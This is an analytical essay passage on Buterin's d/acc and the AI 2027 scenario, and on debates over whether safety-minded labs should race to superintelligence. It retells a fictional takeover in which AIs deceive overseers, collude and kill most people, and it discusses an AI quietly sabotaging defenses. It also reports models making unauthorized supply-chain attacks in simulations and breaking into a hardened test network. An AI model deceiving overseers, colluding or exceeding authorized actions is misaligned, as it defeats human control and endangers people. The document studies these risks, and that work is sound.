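Entrepreneur First's omission of decentralization matters most, because it had money to invest and could have made decentralization a condition of funding. Clifford did not argue for central control, and his interest in human agency suggests he opposed it. But leaving decentralization to each founder does not address Buterin's main complaint about earlier safety plans, which was that they relied on the right people being in charge.

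Even a program with the right conditions would need to check whether its projects met them. Gitcoin's *dacc ecosystem funding defensive technology* calls d/acc "a banner without an army" and says nobody has checked which projects live up to their defensive claims. Gitcoin proposes to start with a better map of the projects, adding energy as a category to Buterin's division between atoms and bits. But a map wouldn't show whether the projects work. For an air filter, someone would have to measure infections, and for an interceptor, someone would have to find out who was buying it and what they were shooting at. If several independent groups published such assessments, funders could compare them, and no single group would decide what counts as d/acc.

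## Do AI takeover scenarios underestimate human defenses?

In July 2025 Buterin tested d/acc against *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario published three months earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four others, including Scott Alexander. They wanted a forecast concrete enough for people to argue with. *AI 2027* has two endings, and Buterin responded to the one in which nearly everyone dies.

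In this "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research in 2027. Its staff find signs that their best AI, Agent-4, is working against them. But a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so a committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using it. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 instead of people. Agent-5 gives such good advice that politicians and generals come to depend on it, and it takes charge of a huge military buildup. It then strikes a secret bargain with its equally disloyal Chinese counterpart. In 2029 the two countries celebrate a peace deal and hand their computers over to a joint successor, Consensus-1. The next year, to take the land that people live on, Consensus-1 kills most of them within hours with engineered diseases, and its drones hunt down the survivors.

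### New powers for both sides

Buterin objected that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. Medicine in the story has cured cancer and aging by 2029, and he thought a civilization that can do that can also protect its buildings from germs. He also argued that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install some sensors, lamps and filters. He left aside whether superhuman AI would be hostile by default and when it would arrive, though he expected it later than 2027.

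The story's numbers support him. By the end of 2028, its factories make a million robots a month. If a tenth of one month's robots only installed air filters, each equipping one room a day, they would equip three million rooms a month. If that seems absurd, the factories that make the attack possible are also doubtful.

However, defense may require more building than attack. A disease can start in one laboratory, while air filters have to go into every school, office and train. Faster science helps both sides, but it could help the attacker sooner.

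### Disease

Buterin would combine cleaner air with tests that show within hours whether someone is infected, sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses, and treatments that strengthen the immune system. Together, these must bring the average number of people each patient infects below one and provide a warning before a disease has spread unnoticed to everyone.

He estimates that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt isolation by a factor of 3 and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to a factor of 18. He gives a cautious range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop even measles. In a population without immunity, each measles patient infects about 12 to 18 others, so his claim holds only near the top of his range.

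It also depends on nearly everyone taking part. Suppose that clean air reaches only half the places where people infect one another, tests reach half of those infected, and treatments reach half the population. Transmission then falls to (0.5 + 0.5/4) × (0.5 + 0.5/3) × (0.5 + 0.5/1.5), or about 35 percent of its original level. That is a cut by a factor of 2.9 instead of 18:

| New infections per patient without defenses | With full adoption | With half adoption |
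|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 1.04 |
| 15 | 0.83 | 5.21 |

Half-finished defenses would stop a mild epidemic, but an attacker would presumably choose something worse. Buterin also grants that his defenses don't cover insect-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. He thinks neither could produce the sudden, complete victory in the story.

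He concedes that a war fought with AI-designed diseases would be extremely dangerous whatever people did, but argues that defenses could help even if they didn't ensure a human victory. An AI that already holds a strong position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure might deter it from attacking. For example, an AI with a 95 percent chance of getting what it wants by waiting would be foolish to launch an attack with an 80 percent chance of success.

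Deterrence of this kind delays an attack without removing the threat, because a patient AI can use the delay to weaken the defenses. Consensus-1 does roughly this, waiting unusually long before it strikes because every extra month makes success more certain. The LessWrong commenter Viliam made the related point that an attacker could discourage people from preparing, keep track of those who did, and then attack in several ways at once.

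Buterin accepts that his biological defenses depend on other conditions. Local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control must run physical security, including protection against drones. He thinks this is uncertain, because governments could get lazy and all depend on one company, or they could choose locally developed and open-source tools. The AI must also be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once or persuade people that they don't need any. Pessimists usually assume the AI will succeed at both, so he spends most of the rest of his reply on these last two conditions.

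### Hacking

According to Buterin, many security professionals think that attackers will always find a way in, so the best anyone can do is fix flaws quickly and keep some stolen keys to the other side's systems as a deterrent. He still expects bug-finding AI to favor defenders in the long run, though he admits that an attacker with sole access to it will find plenty of flaws in the meantime.

His argument requires only that nobody can take over the systems that keep people alive. He expects companies to keep writing careless code for things that don't matter much, and some flaws will remain because human intentions are hard to specify. But engineers can isolate the critical systems and keep the code they rely on short. If careful programmers leave one dangerous flaw in every 10,000 lines, a system that trusts 10 million lines has about 1,000, while an isolated controller with 5,000 lines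 probably has none.

Buterin's evidence that software is becoming more secure is weak. He relies on a chart, compiled by an AI research tool, that shows bug rates falling but assumes programmers use top-quality security techniques, which most don't. The hardware needs to be trustworthy too, and he wants factories to build checks into every step of making critical chips.

The story features 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI that think 2,400 times as fast as people. He also argues that if these copies couldn't write code without serious flaws, superintelligence would be far less powerful than Kokotajlo and his co-writers imagine. This is a good argument that secure code is technically possible, but it helps people only if some of the copies are working for them.

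### Persuasion

An AI wouldn't have to break through any defenses if it could convince people not to build them. To protect against this, Buterin proposes a more fragmented internet, so that no single channel reaches everybody, and a personal AI that runs on its owner's device and is loyal to the owner. He cites Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone, as an early example of this kind of personal protection. He thinks that even a personal AI slightly weaker than the persuader would give its owner a much better chance than they would have alone.

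He says that getting such an adviser to everyone within a few years would be very difficult. If a few decisions determine the outcome, a smaller goal may be enough, because politicians, civil servants and some company staff would need good advisers most. He finds that many of them already consult several AIs.

This defense works better against lies than against the kind of persuasion in *AI 2027*. Agent-5 succeeds there through ordinary lobbying and office politics, and *AI 2027* deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Agent-5's advice is better than anyone else's, but it plays down arguments that would hurt its interests. A personal AI could check every sentence of that advice and find nothing false. It would have to notice what was missing, and then convince a minister to distrust an adviser that had been right for months.

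### Who would build the defenses?

Kokotajlo welcomed the challenge. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), he reposted the essay on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk, and commented on it passage by passage. He agreed that longer timelines leave more room for defense and that relying on one dominant AI would be dangerous. He also suspected that a real conflict would be messier than the quick massacre in his story.

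But he denied that the story assumes defenses don't improve. It includes new missile interceptors, and drones that hunt smaller drones. He thinks the problem is that the same hostile AIs invent and run nearly all of these defenses. He imagines OpenBrain buying up, merging with or crushing its competitors during 2028, leaving no independent company to make the devices Buterin describes. Agent-5 would also control the robots that could install three million air filters a month.

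Kokotajlo expects that the AI could avoid refusing openly by proudly funding many d/acc projects while neglecting the few that would stop a takeover. Tom Davidson, a researcher who partly defended Buterin, thought people might catch this. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defenses and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI kept missing good ideas, its developers could become suspicious and retrain it. Kokotajlo answered that experts often disagree about priorities, so a disappointing list would not prove bad faith. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argued that the test could work if everyone at the company wanted the defenses. Kokotajlo accepted that this would differ from the situation he had been picturing, in which leaders already trusted the AI.

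He makes a similar distinction about war, arguing that good defenses could prevent a sudden defeat without winning the war that followed. A country such as France might have a power grid that no AI could hack and still lose to robot armies built by the world's two largest economies.

Kokotajlo therefore thinks that the most powerful AI at any given time has to be trustworthy, even if weaker ones are not. He compares this to policing, where the police look for murderers because it isn't practical for everyone to wear body armor. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt every wolf. Kokotajlo shares that preference but doubts that armoring the sheep is always possible.

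Buterin did not reply in the LessWrong thread, but his essay contains part of an answer. He agrees that defense is unrealistic when one group gets very far ahead of everyone else, but he treats the size of that lead as something people can influence, for instance by spreading AI more widely. He also objects that relying on one trustworthy AI leaves no backup. If its developers make a mistake, they have already given up the means to resist the AI, and he doesn't see how humanity would ever stop depending on it.

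Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write his own version of the story, with a page on the preparations people could start right away and a clear point where events take a different course. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the loyal advisers in time. This is a fair test, because a story has to show the order in which things happen, which a list of useful technologies can leave out.

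### Attacks nobody listed

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objected to the method of examining disease, hacking and persuasion in turn. He argued that a superintelligence that wanted to kill people would probably choose a better plan than any a human can think of. In his view, *AI 2027* includes diseases because a story needs a specific ending, so showing that they might fail is little evidence that people would survive.

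Buterin has no direct reply to this, except to say that both his arguments and the story are speculative. Some of the defenses he favors, such as clean air and formal verification, work against threats that nobody has identified, but only if those threats arrive by a route the defenses cover.

The weaknesses in cryptography that AI companies disclosed in December 2026 support Demski's point. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities in ways people had not considered, and that any fixed list of its abilities is a bad starting point. But the warnings to upgrade came before any known attack, so a surprise does not always leave defenders helpless.

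### Is there enough time?

Buterin's reply gets stronger the later superintelligence arrives, as he and Kokotajlo both say. For most of 2026, defenders seemed to have a bit more time than in the AI 2027 scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent. At 65 percent, the leap from fully automated programming to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029.

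Their timelines had already begun to shorten by April. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that companies would value more than all their human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In November the forecasts shortened sharply. METR, a research group that measures what AI can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, an acceleration that came five months earlier than in the story. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent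 chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

These forecasts rest heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Even in the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model, what they now think happened had less than a 4 percent chance, so the model was missing something. But others have moved in the same direction. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover within six to 12 months. Later that November, Buterin claimed only medium confidence in his own views and called anyone more certain "totally crazy".

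If the forecasts of short timelines are right, people will not have time to carry out much of Buterin's biodefense program. Nobody is going to refit most of the world's buildings by the end of 2027. Software is more promising, since a company can send a security update to a billion phones in a few weeks, but hospitals and power stations often run old systems that their owners are afraid to update.

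### Can defenders have an AI of their own?

Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader during the fastest period of progress. That part of his wish looks more realistic than it did in 2025. A later scenario from his organization, the AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gave OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind because several real companies were then competing for the lead.

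A one-month lag may matter more than it sounds, because in September 2027 of the original story, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress in its training methods every week. A rival one month behind would lack about four years of that progress, and one six months behind would lack about 26. Davidson replied that thinking isn't the only thing that takes time, and that a six-month delay matters much less if a takeover requires factories and armies that take years to build. The two of them disagree mainly about whether a hostile AI could win with ideas before it had built much.

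Defenders who don't want to rely on a leading company can use open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found in 2025 that these models were six to ten months behind the best closed models in its internal evaluations. The gap then narrowed, but AISI warned that open-weight models might not match the jumps in hacking ability that came after February 2026. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes an industry figure who said AISI estimated that the best models' offensive ability was doubling every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind has about a third of the best model's offensive ability.

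Defenders have to ask the leading companies for stronger tools. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, only to vetted experts. This restriction keeps the model away from criminals, but it also lets the company decide who can defend themselves with it.

Having several AIs would protect people only if at least one of them sided with humans. Suppose five companies each have a 50 percent chance of building a hostile AI. If the chances are independent, all five AIs will be hostile only about 3 percent of the time. Demski argued that the chances are not independent, because the companies use similar methods and data. If a single shared flaw determines whether the AIs are hostile, all five will be hostile half the time, and adding another hundred companies won't lower that probability.

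AISI's tests suggest that the worry is practical. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Such attacks tamper with software that other people will install. This behavior is alarming in a model that might write everyone's security updates, but breaking rules to finish a task doesn't necessarily mean that a model is plotting against humanity.

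Hostile AIs might also fail to cooperate with each other. Davidson suggested that one of them could inform on the others for a reward, and that people could make a credible offer because they have courts and contracts. Finnveden thought people probably wouldn't offer enough to satisfy an AI that wanted a large share of all future resources. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, doubted that people could hold a superintelligence to any bargain, since it could cheat as soon as it no longer needed them.

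### Are the defenses in place?

Useful defenses often exist for years before people install them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, asked in the LessWrong thread where he could find the AI that talks people out of delusions that chatbots have encouraged. Chatbots had already harmed people this way, and he asked why nobody had built the remedy beforehand. He added that even Covid had not led governments to stop risky virus research or spend heavily on preventing the next pandemic.

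A test from December 2026 shows how quickly defenses can fall behind. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an attack on AISI's small, weakly defended practice network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder test that imitates the network of a company doing secret research. It had modern security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that its designers expected it to hold out "for a lot longer" than it did.

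AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the test network in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts GPT-6.2 Astra's record at 12 out of 12. A model with a 75 percent success rate would have only about a 3 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The new models started with only a goal and worked out their own techniques by forming hypotheses and running experiments. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

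The conditions favored the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, the systems lacked recent updates, and a setup error gave the models better access than planned. The network was small and, unusually for a modern company, used no cloud services. Most important for Buterin's argument, the network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond.

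A security team could have made a big difference. If an attack takes 20 steps and the defenders have a 10 percent chance of noticing each one, the attacker goes unnoticed about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). At $168 a try, the attacker can afford to try again, but the defenders learn what to fix from each failure.

The test therefore has the imbalance that Buterin complained about in *AI 2027*, since one side had a powerful new AI and the other did not. It is strong evidence that good but unattended defenses no longer stop the best models. We don't yet know whether defenders with an equally good AI would win. If OpenAI let it, a company could run the model against its own network first for the price of one attack, but it would then have to repair what the model found, which could take months.

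There is also some evidence that hardening helps. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but its attacks on fully hardened targets failed. Irregular and AISI tested different systems, so both results can be right.

After the AISI test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience right away. Buterin's argument depends on this kind of response, but the advice came after the models had the ability AISI tested.

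### Why slower AI still helps

Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in 30, because people would have longer to prepare. He therefore does not conclude that good defenses make it safe to hurry. For example, a country that installs air-cleaning systems in 10 percent of its buildings each year would cover 30 percent in three years, when a dangerous disease would still spread, and all of them in ten.

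He thinks a treaty on the most advanced AI hardware is probably the least intrusive way to slow down AI. The treaty would fit well with cyber defense, because inspectors could also verify any chips that owners can verify. He again insists that it must not exempt armies, because letting only them ignore it might increase the danger.

Buterin also supports rules that force AI companies to be more transparent, and work on making AI behave well, as long as it doesn't become work on making AI more powerful. Most people in AI safety agree with him on these points, but many disagree with him about open-weight models and the race with China. If a large lead makes defense hopeless, it is risky to help one laboratory or country win, or to keep AI from everyone else. He favors publicly funded AI, so that those who run essential services can get new tools quickly. But he does not think releasing a model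 openly justifies speeding up the most advanced AI.

Kokotajlo, who expects defenders to lose if the first superintelligence is hostile, also wants to slow AI development. In November 2026 he and his fellow forecasters called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. He mainly wants time for researchers to learn to make the most powerful AI trustworthy, whereas Buterin mainly wants time to make the rest of the world harder to attack.

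## Should safety-minded laboratories build superintelligence first?

Buterin and Kokotajlo both want to slow AI down, but companies and governments may not agree to it. If they don't, a company that fears superintelligence has to decide whether to stop anyway or keep building and try to stay ahead of less careful rivals. Buterin argued about this in the autumn of 2026 with Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

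*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) divides the options into two broad plans. Plan A is a global pause, ideally lasting decades, in which people learn to align AI, find ways to raise human intelligence, or make the pause permanent. Alexander takes the name from the AI Futures Project. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the project's own Plan A as basically an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate the most advanced AI.

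Plan C is for a world where nobody gets a global pause in time:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. When their AI is on the brink of superintelligence, they pause together. The pause can last only as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless rival.
3. They spend that time on alignment research, which Alexander calls burning the lead.
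4. Just before the rival catches up, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned.

Alexander admits that having safety-minded laboratories build superintelligence first is dangerous, but he objects to people who reject it even as a backup. He named their position SURA, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". As he describes it, a careful company must stop even if its rivals continue, its worried employees must quit even if they work on alignment, and a worried country must restrict AI even if other countries keep racing.

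### The case for a backup

The best argument for plan C is that alignment research would be more productive just before superintelligence than it is now. Researchers working with an AI close to superintelligence would see the problems they actually have to solve, and the AI could do much of the work. If it made alignment research 20 times as fast, a two-month pause would produce over three years' worth of progress at today's pace.

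Alexander also thinks that a global pause is the best outcome but unlikely, which means much of humanity's chance of survival depends on what happens without one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people have a 90 percent chance of surviving with a pause. Without one, they have a 30 percent chance if careful companies are in the lead and a 10 percent chance if those companies have dropped out.

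| Strategy | Chance of a global pause | Chance of survival without one | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for a pause, keep plan C ready | 20% | 30% | 42% |
| Careful companies drop out, pause slightly likelier | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| Careful companies drop out, pause twice as likely | 40% | 10% | 42% |
| Campaign for stopping that leaves plan C intact | 25% | 30% | 45% |

On these numbers, dropping out is worthwhile only if it at least doubles the chance of a global pause, and Alexander doubts it would raise the chance at all.

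Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, supports him by arguing that precautions such as closer monitoring during training are expensive, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect his views. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. That view makes an immediate pause look premature, but it also leaves more time to negotiate a joint one.

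### What if everyone did it?

Buterin replied on November 28 that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way, a moral rule he says he learned largely from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s. In one of those essays, Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin similarly prefers technologies that help defenders more than attackers. A lead in AI is a symmetric weapon, since a tyrant can use a data center to train a model as easily as a careful company can.

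He adds that being sure of one's cause is poor evidence of being right. He cites Bitcoin's "block size war", a long fight over how many transactions the network should handle at once, in which both camps believed they were defending Bitcoin. If most conflicts are like that, someone who shows an opponent no mercy may be destroying something just as worthwhile.

Plan C looks different once rivals respond to it. Suppose a careful company would reach the brink of superintelligence in 24 months and its rival in 26, and that either could get there four months sooner by hurrying:

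| Who hurries | Careful company reaches the brink | Rival reaches the brink | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 24 | Month 26 | 2 months |
| Only the careful company | Month 20 | Month 26 | 6 months |
| Both | Month 20 | Month 22 | 2 months |

If only the careful company hurries, it triples its time for safety work, and superintelligence still arrives in month 26. If the rival hurries too, superintelligence arrives four months earlier and nobody gains any time for safety. The rest of the world also has four fewer months to negotiate a treaty or install defenses. Alexander's case is strongest if the rival is already going as fast as it can. But a rival can speed up by copying the leader, and the leader's success helps the rival raise money.

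Buterin expects the same problem among companies that all consider themselves careful. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he thinks they might start to see one another's faster work or weaker safeguards as threats. Plan C requires these companies to trust each other enough to pause together at the point when each has the most to gain from cheating.

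The test is not decisive, though. If every company really followed plan C, they would all pause together and the race would end. The problem is companies that wrongly believe they are the careful ones. SURA passes the test easily, since nobody would build superintelligence if everyone stopped. But pacifism passes too, and a rule that works very well when everyone obeys it can still leave people helpless against someone who doesn't.

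### Ukraine or a militia?

Alexander made roughly this point in his reply to Buterin, part of which Pace reproduces. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. If both fail, he sees no reason to press the better side to surrender. He hates war but would not ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert. He would like a world without nuclear weapons but does not think one country should disarm while its enemies stay armed. For similar reasons, he votes for the Democrats as the lesser evil and stays on Twitter.

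Pace answers with different comparisons. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it too. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

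A careful company that builds superintelligence might kill everyone on Earth, a risk Ukraine's army does not take by defending its country. Pace's comparisons include this danger, but Alexander's leave it out. However, the Mexican government in Pace's story can stop both groups, while plan C is meant for a situation in which nobody can. In a harder version of the story, the government would have collapsed and the cartels would be a week from taking the capital, and the question would be what the citizens should do.

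The Manhattan Project is a partial precedent. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb program, but almost everyone stayed except the physicist Joseph Rotblat. People who join a race for a good reason may not leave when the reason disappears. This is a risk for plan C, which depends on companies stopping at a time they choose themselves.

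### Large and small coalitions

Buterin traces the disagreement to a change of outlook among people who write about AI in the San Francisco Bay Area. He thinks they have moved from looking for rules that nearly everyone could accept ("large-coalition" thinking) to asking how the right group can win ("small-coalition" thinking). He compares Alexander's post with a tweet by Suhail, an American tech entrepreneur. He calls the tweet domineering and the post wise and carefully considered, but thinks both amount in practice to advising the good people to build powerful AI before the bad ones do.

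That is harsh on Alexander, whose first two choices are both pauses. It is a fairer description of companies that follow plan C, since they train stronger models as fast as they can in the meantime.

Much of Buterin's concern is about people outside the coalition. According to EconoTimes, he contrasts today's arguments about who should control AI with older ideals such as open-source software and internet protocols that anyone may use without permission. He also notes that AI companies' plans to share their profits focus on their own countries and give nobody else an enforceable claim. A fund that paid every American would leave out about 96 percent of the world's population.

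Two weeks before *Against SURA*, Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) defended the companies against the charge that their warnings are a trick to get competitors banned. He writes that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. He cites the 2024 round of Grace and colleagues' survey, in which over half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but Buterin's argument doesn't depend on anyone lying, because the people he expects to race are sincere and sure they are right.

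Plan C also says little about what happens after the release. If a careless rival is a month behind, it will soon have a superintelligence too. The first superintelligence could prevent that, but an AI able to stop every other AI project in the world would have the kind of power that Buterin objected to in MAGIC and in pivotal acts. If the first superintelligence leaves the rival alone, the careful company's work protects people only as long as a good superintelligence can hold off a bad one. d/acc's defenses would then be useful, whoever finished first.

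### Can a company stop without giving up?

Mowshowitz, who wants development to stop, criticized Alexander from the other side. He accepts that a global pause may well fail, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes. But he doesn't think every person or group has to prepare for both, and he expects reasonable campaigns for stopping to help even plan C. Educating politicians, for instance, makes a treaty more likely and helps a careful company that later needs the government's support. He would expect something like the last row in the table of survival chances.

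He is less sure whether plan C could work. Alignment may be nearly impossible in a hurry, or merely difficult, and building superintelligence could end badly even if researchers solve alignment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives a reason for pessimism. Engineers don't write an AI's behavior line by line, so they can't debug it like ordinary software. Training determines hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, and researchers can interpret only parts of the result. In plan C they would also depend on help from an AI whose loyalty they had not yet established. If it were already working against them, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, faster research would make things worse.

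A third option is to stop for a while and see what the others do. Irving (2026) complains in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacks the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps all research aimed at making AI more capable. It moves the staff to alignment and improving its products, so it keeps its people and its income. If nobody follows, it starts training again.

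A company might prefer to promise that it will pause if its rivals do. Irving thinks this is harder than it sounds, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions, which companies rarely do. If it pauses without waiting for them, it can define the pause to suit its own teams and adjust the terms later to match what others are willing to do.

Better measurements would make promises easier to check. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to track progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. A steady perplexity would suggest that a company was keeping its promise, but only if inspectors could test its secret models too.

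### Open weights and the length of the lead

Open-weight models can shorten the time available for plan C's pause. In the summer of 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and planned to release its weights. According to Scientific American, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Moonshot's own tests but trailed Claude Fable 5. On December 3 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market.

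Other closed companies are much closer to the frontier than the open models are. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it needs one. If Anthropic paused alone, its closed rivals would overtake it long before the open models did. A joint pause by all the leading American companies could last about three months before the open models caught up. The companies' secret models may be further ahead than that, though a pause close to superintelligence would also give others time to copy what was already public.

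One way to copy a model is distillation, in which developers train another model on the stronger model's answers. American companies call some of the laboratories that do this "distillation attackers". Buterin finds it hard to take the insult seriously, and he sympathizes with open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere. He thinks that if AI turns out to be as important as the industrial revolution, people will naturally want to share it with all of humanity rather than let a few people in one country decide who gets first-class treatment. He also argues that published weights reduce the closed companies' advantage and give more people tools for defense.

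*An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), addressed to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, goes further and proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold argues that this would slow the race. It could do so by making the most advanced models less profitable, since anyone could sell access to a model the day it came out. But Gold would exempt models that companies use only internally. A company following plan C could therefore still use its strongest AI secretly for research, and the law would give it a new reason to keep that AI secret.

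Some people would rather ban open weights. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) examines whether governments could enforce such a ban and how it would affect countries that want to control their own digital systems. A ban could stop large cloud companies from running the models, though nobody could recall existing copies. But a country that gave up open models would depend on foreign companies and their governments. In the summer of 2026, US restrictions on exporting Anthropic's best models lasted only weeks, but they showed other countries how quickly they could lose access.

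The best recent evidence for keeping a lead is the cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies disclosed days after Buterin's essay. Mowshowitz remarked that some surprises of this kind could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead. If anyone could have downloaded an equally capable model, thieves might have found the weaknesses at the same time as the companies. But the secrecy left Ethereum's developers relying on rumors, which suggests that a lead of a few months is most useful when the leader uses it to help everyone else repair their systems.

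### Splitting a model between countries

Buterin also considers what he would do if he were more convinced that superintelligence is near and more afraid of open weights, but kept the moral views he admired in Alexander. One of his suggestions is a "transparent sandbox" that physically divides a model's weights between jurisdictions, so no single organization has a complete copy.

Large models are quite well suited to being split among countries, because they process text in a series of layers. If a model has 100 layers, five countries could each hold 20. To produce a word, the first country's computers would run their layers and send the resulting numbers to the second country, and so on through all five. Any country could stop the model by switching off its part, and a thief who broke into one data center would get only a fifth of the weights.

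The distance between countries would make the model slow. If each link took 80 milliseconds, each word would take at least 0.4 seconds, and 100,000 words of reasoning would take about 11 hours. The model could still serve many users at once, because the computers in each country could work on other requests while they waited. Someone worried about a runaway superintelligence might welcome the slower thinking.

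The design has weak points. Four of the countries could exclude the fifth by training replacements for its 20 layers, which would cost far less than training a whole model. The countries would also have to keep the weights divided during training, because a company that trained the model alone could keep a copy. Splitting the weights controls who can run the AI but does not make it loyal, so if all five governments trusted a model that was deceiving them, they would keep running it.

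Still, the sandbox is useful because it offers an alternative to both publishing a dangerous model and trusting one company with it. Like the soft pause, which requires three signatures, it raises the question of who picks the holders.

### What Anthropic has done

CA23 reads Anthropic's behavior as something close to plan C. On this reading, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and will then spend its lead on alignment and gamble on using the result to make the world safe. CA23 considers the strategy deeply flawed but gives several arguments for it, including that Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success gives a company influence over policy.

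Amodei has also taken steps that look more like Irving's limited pause. When he called for a slowdown in September, he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and asked governments to require the same of its rivals, according to Gold. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has since allowed at least some form of this. So a company that moves first can sometimes get others to follow, at least when the step requires little sacrifice.

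On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced a more expensive step. Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. It would also hold back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and wait 14 days before using each new model for research into more capable AI.

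The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. The effect is small because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, so the large training run can use what researchers learn during the delay, and because other companies have not stopped.

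For someone who favors plan C, the delay is practice at stopping that requires little sacrifice, though it uses up to six weeks of a very short lead before the point when Alexander thinks a lead is most valuable. For a supporter of SURA, it falls far short because Anthropic still intends to train the model. Irving's proposal offers a fairer standard, judging the delay by whether OpenAI, Google and the others postpone their own training before Anthropic resumes in January.
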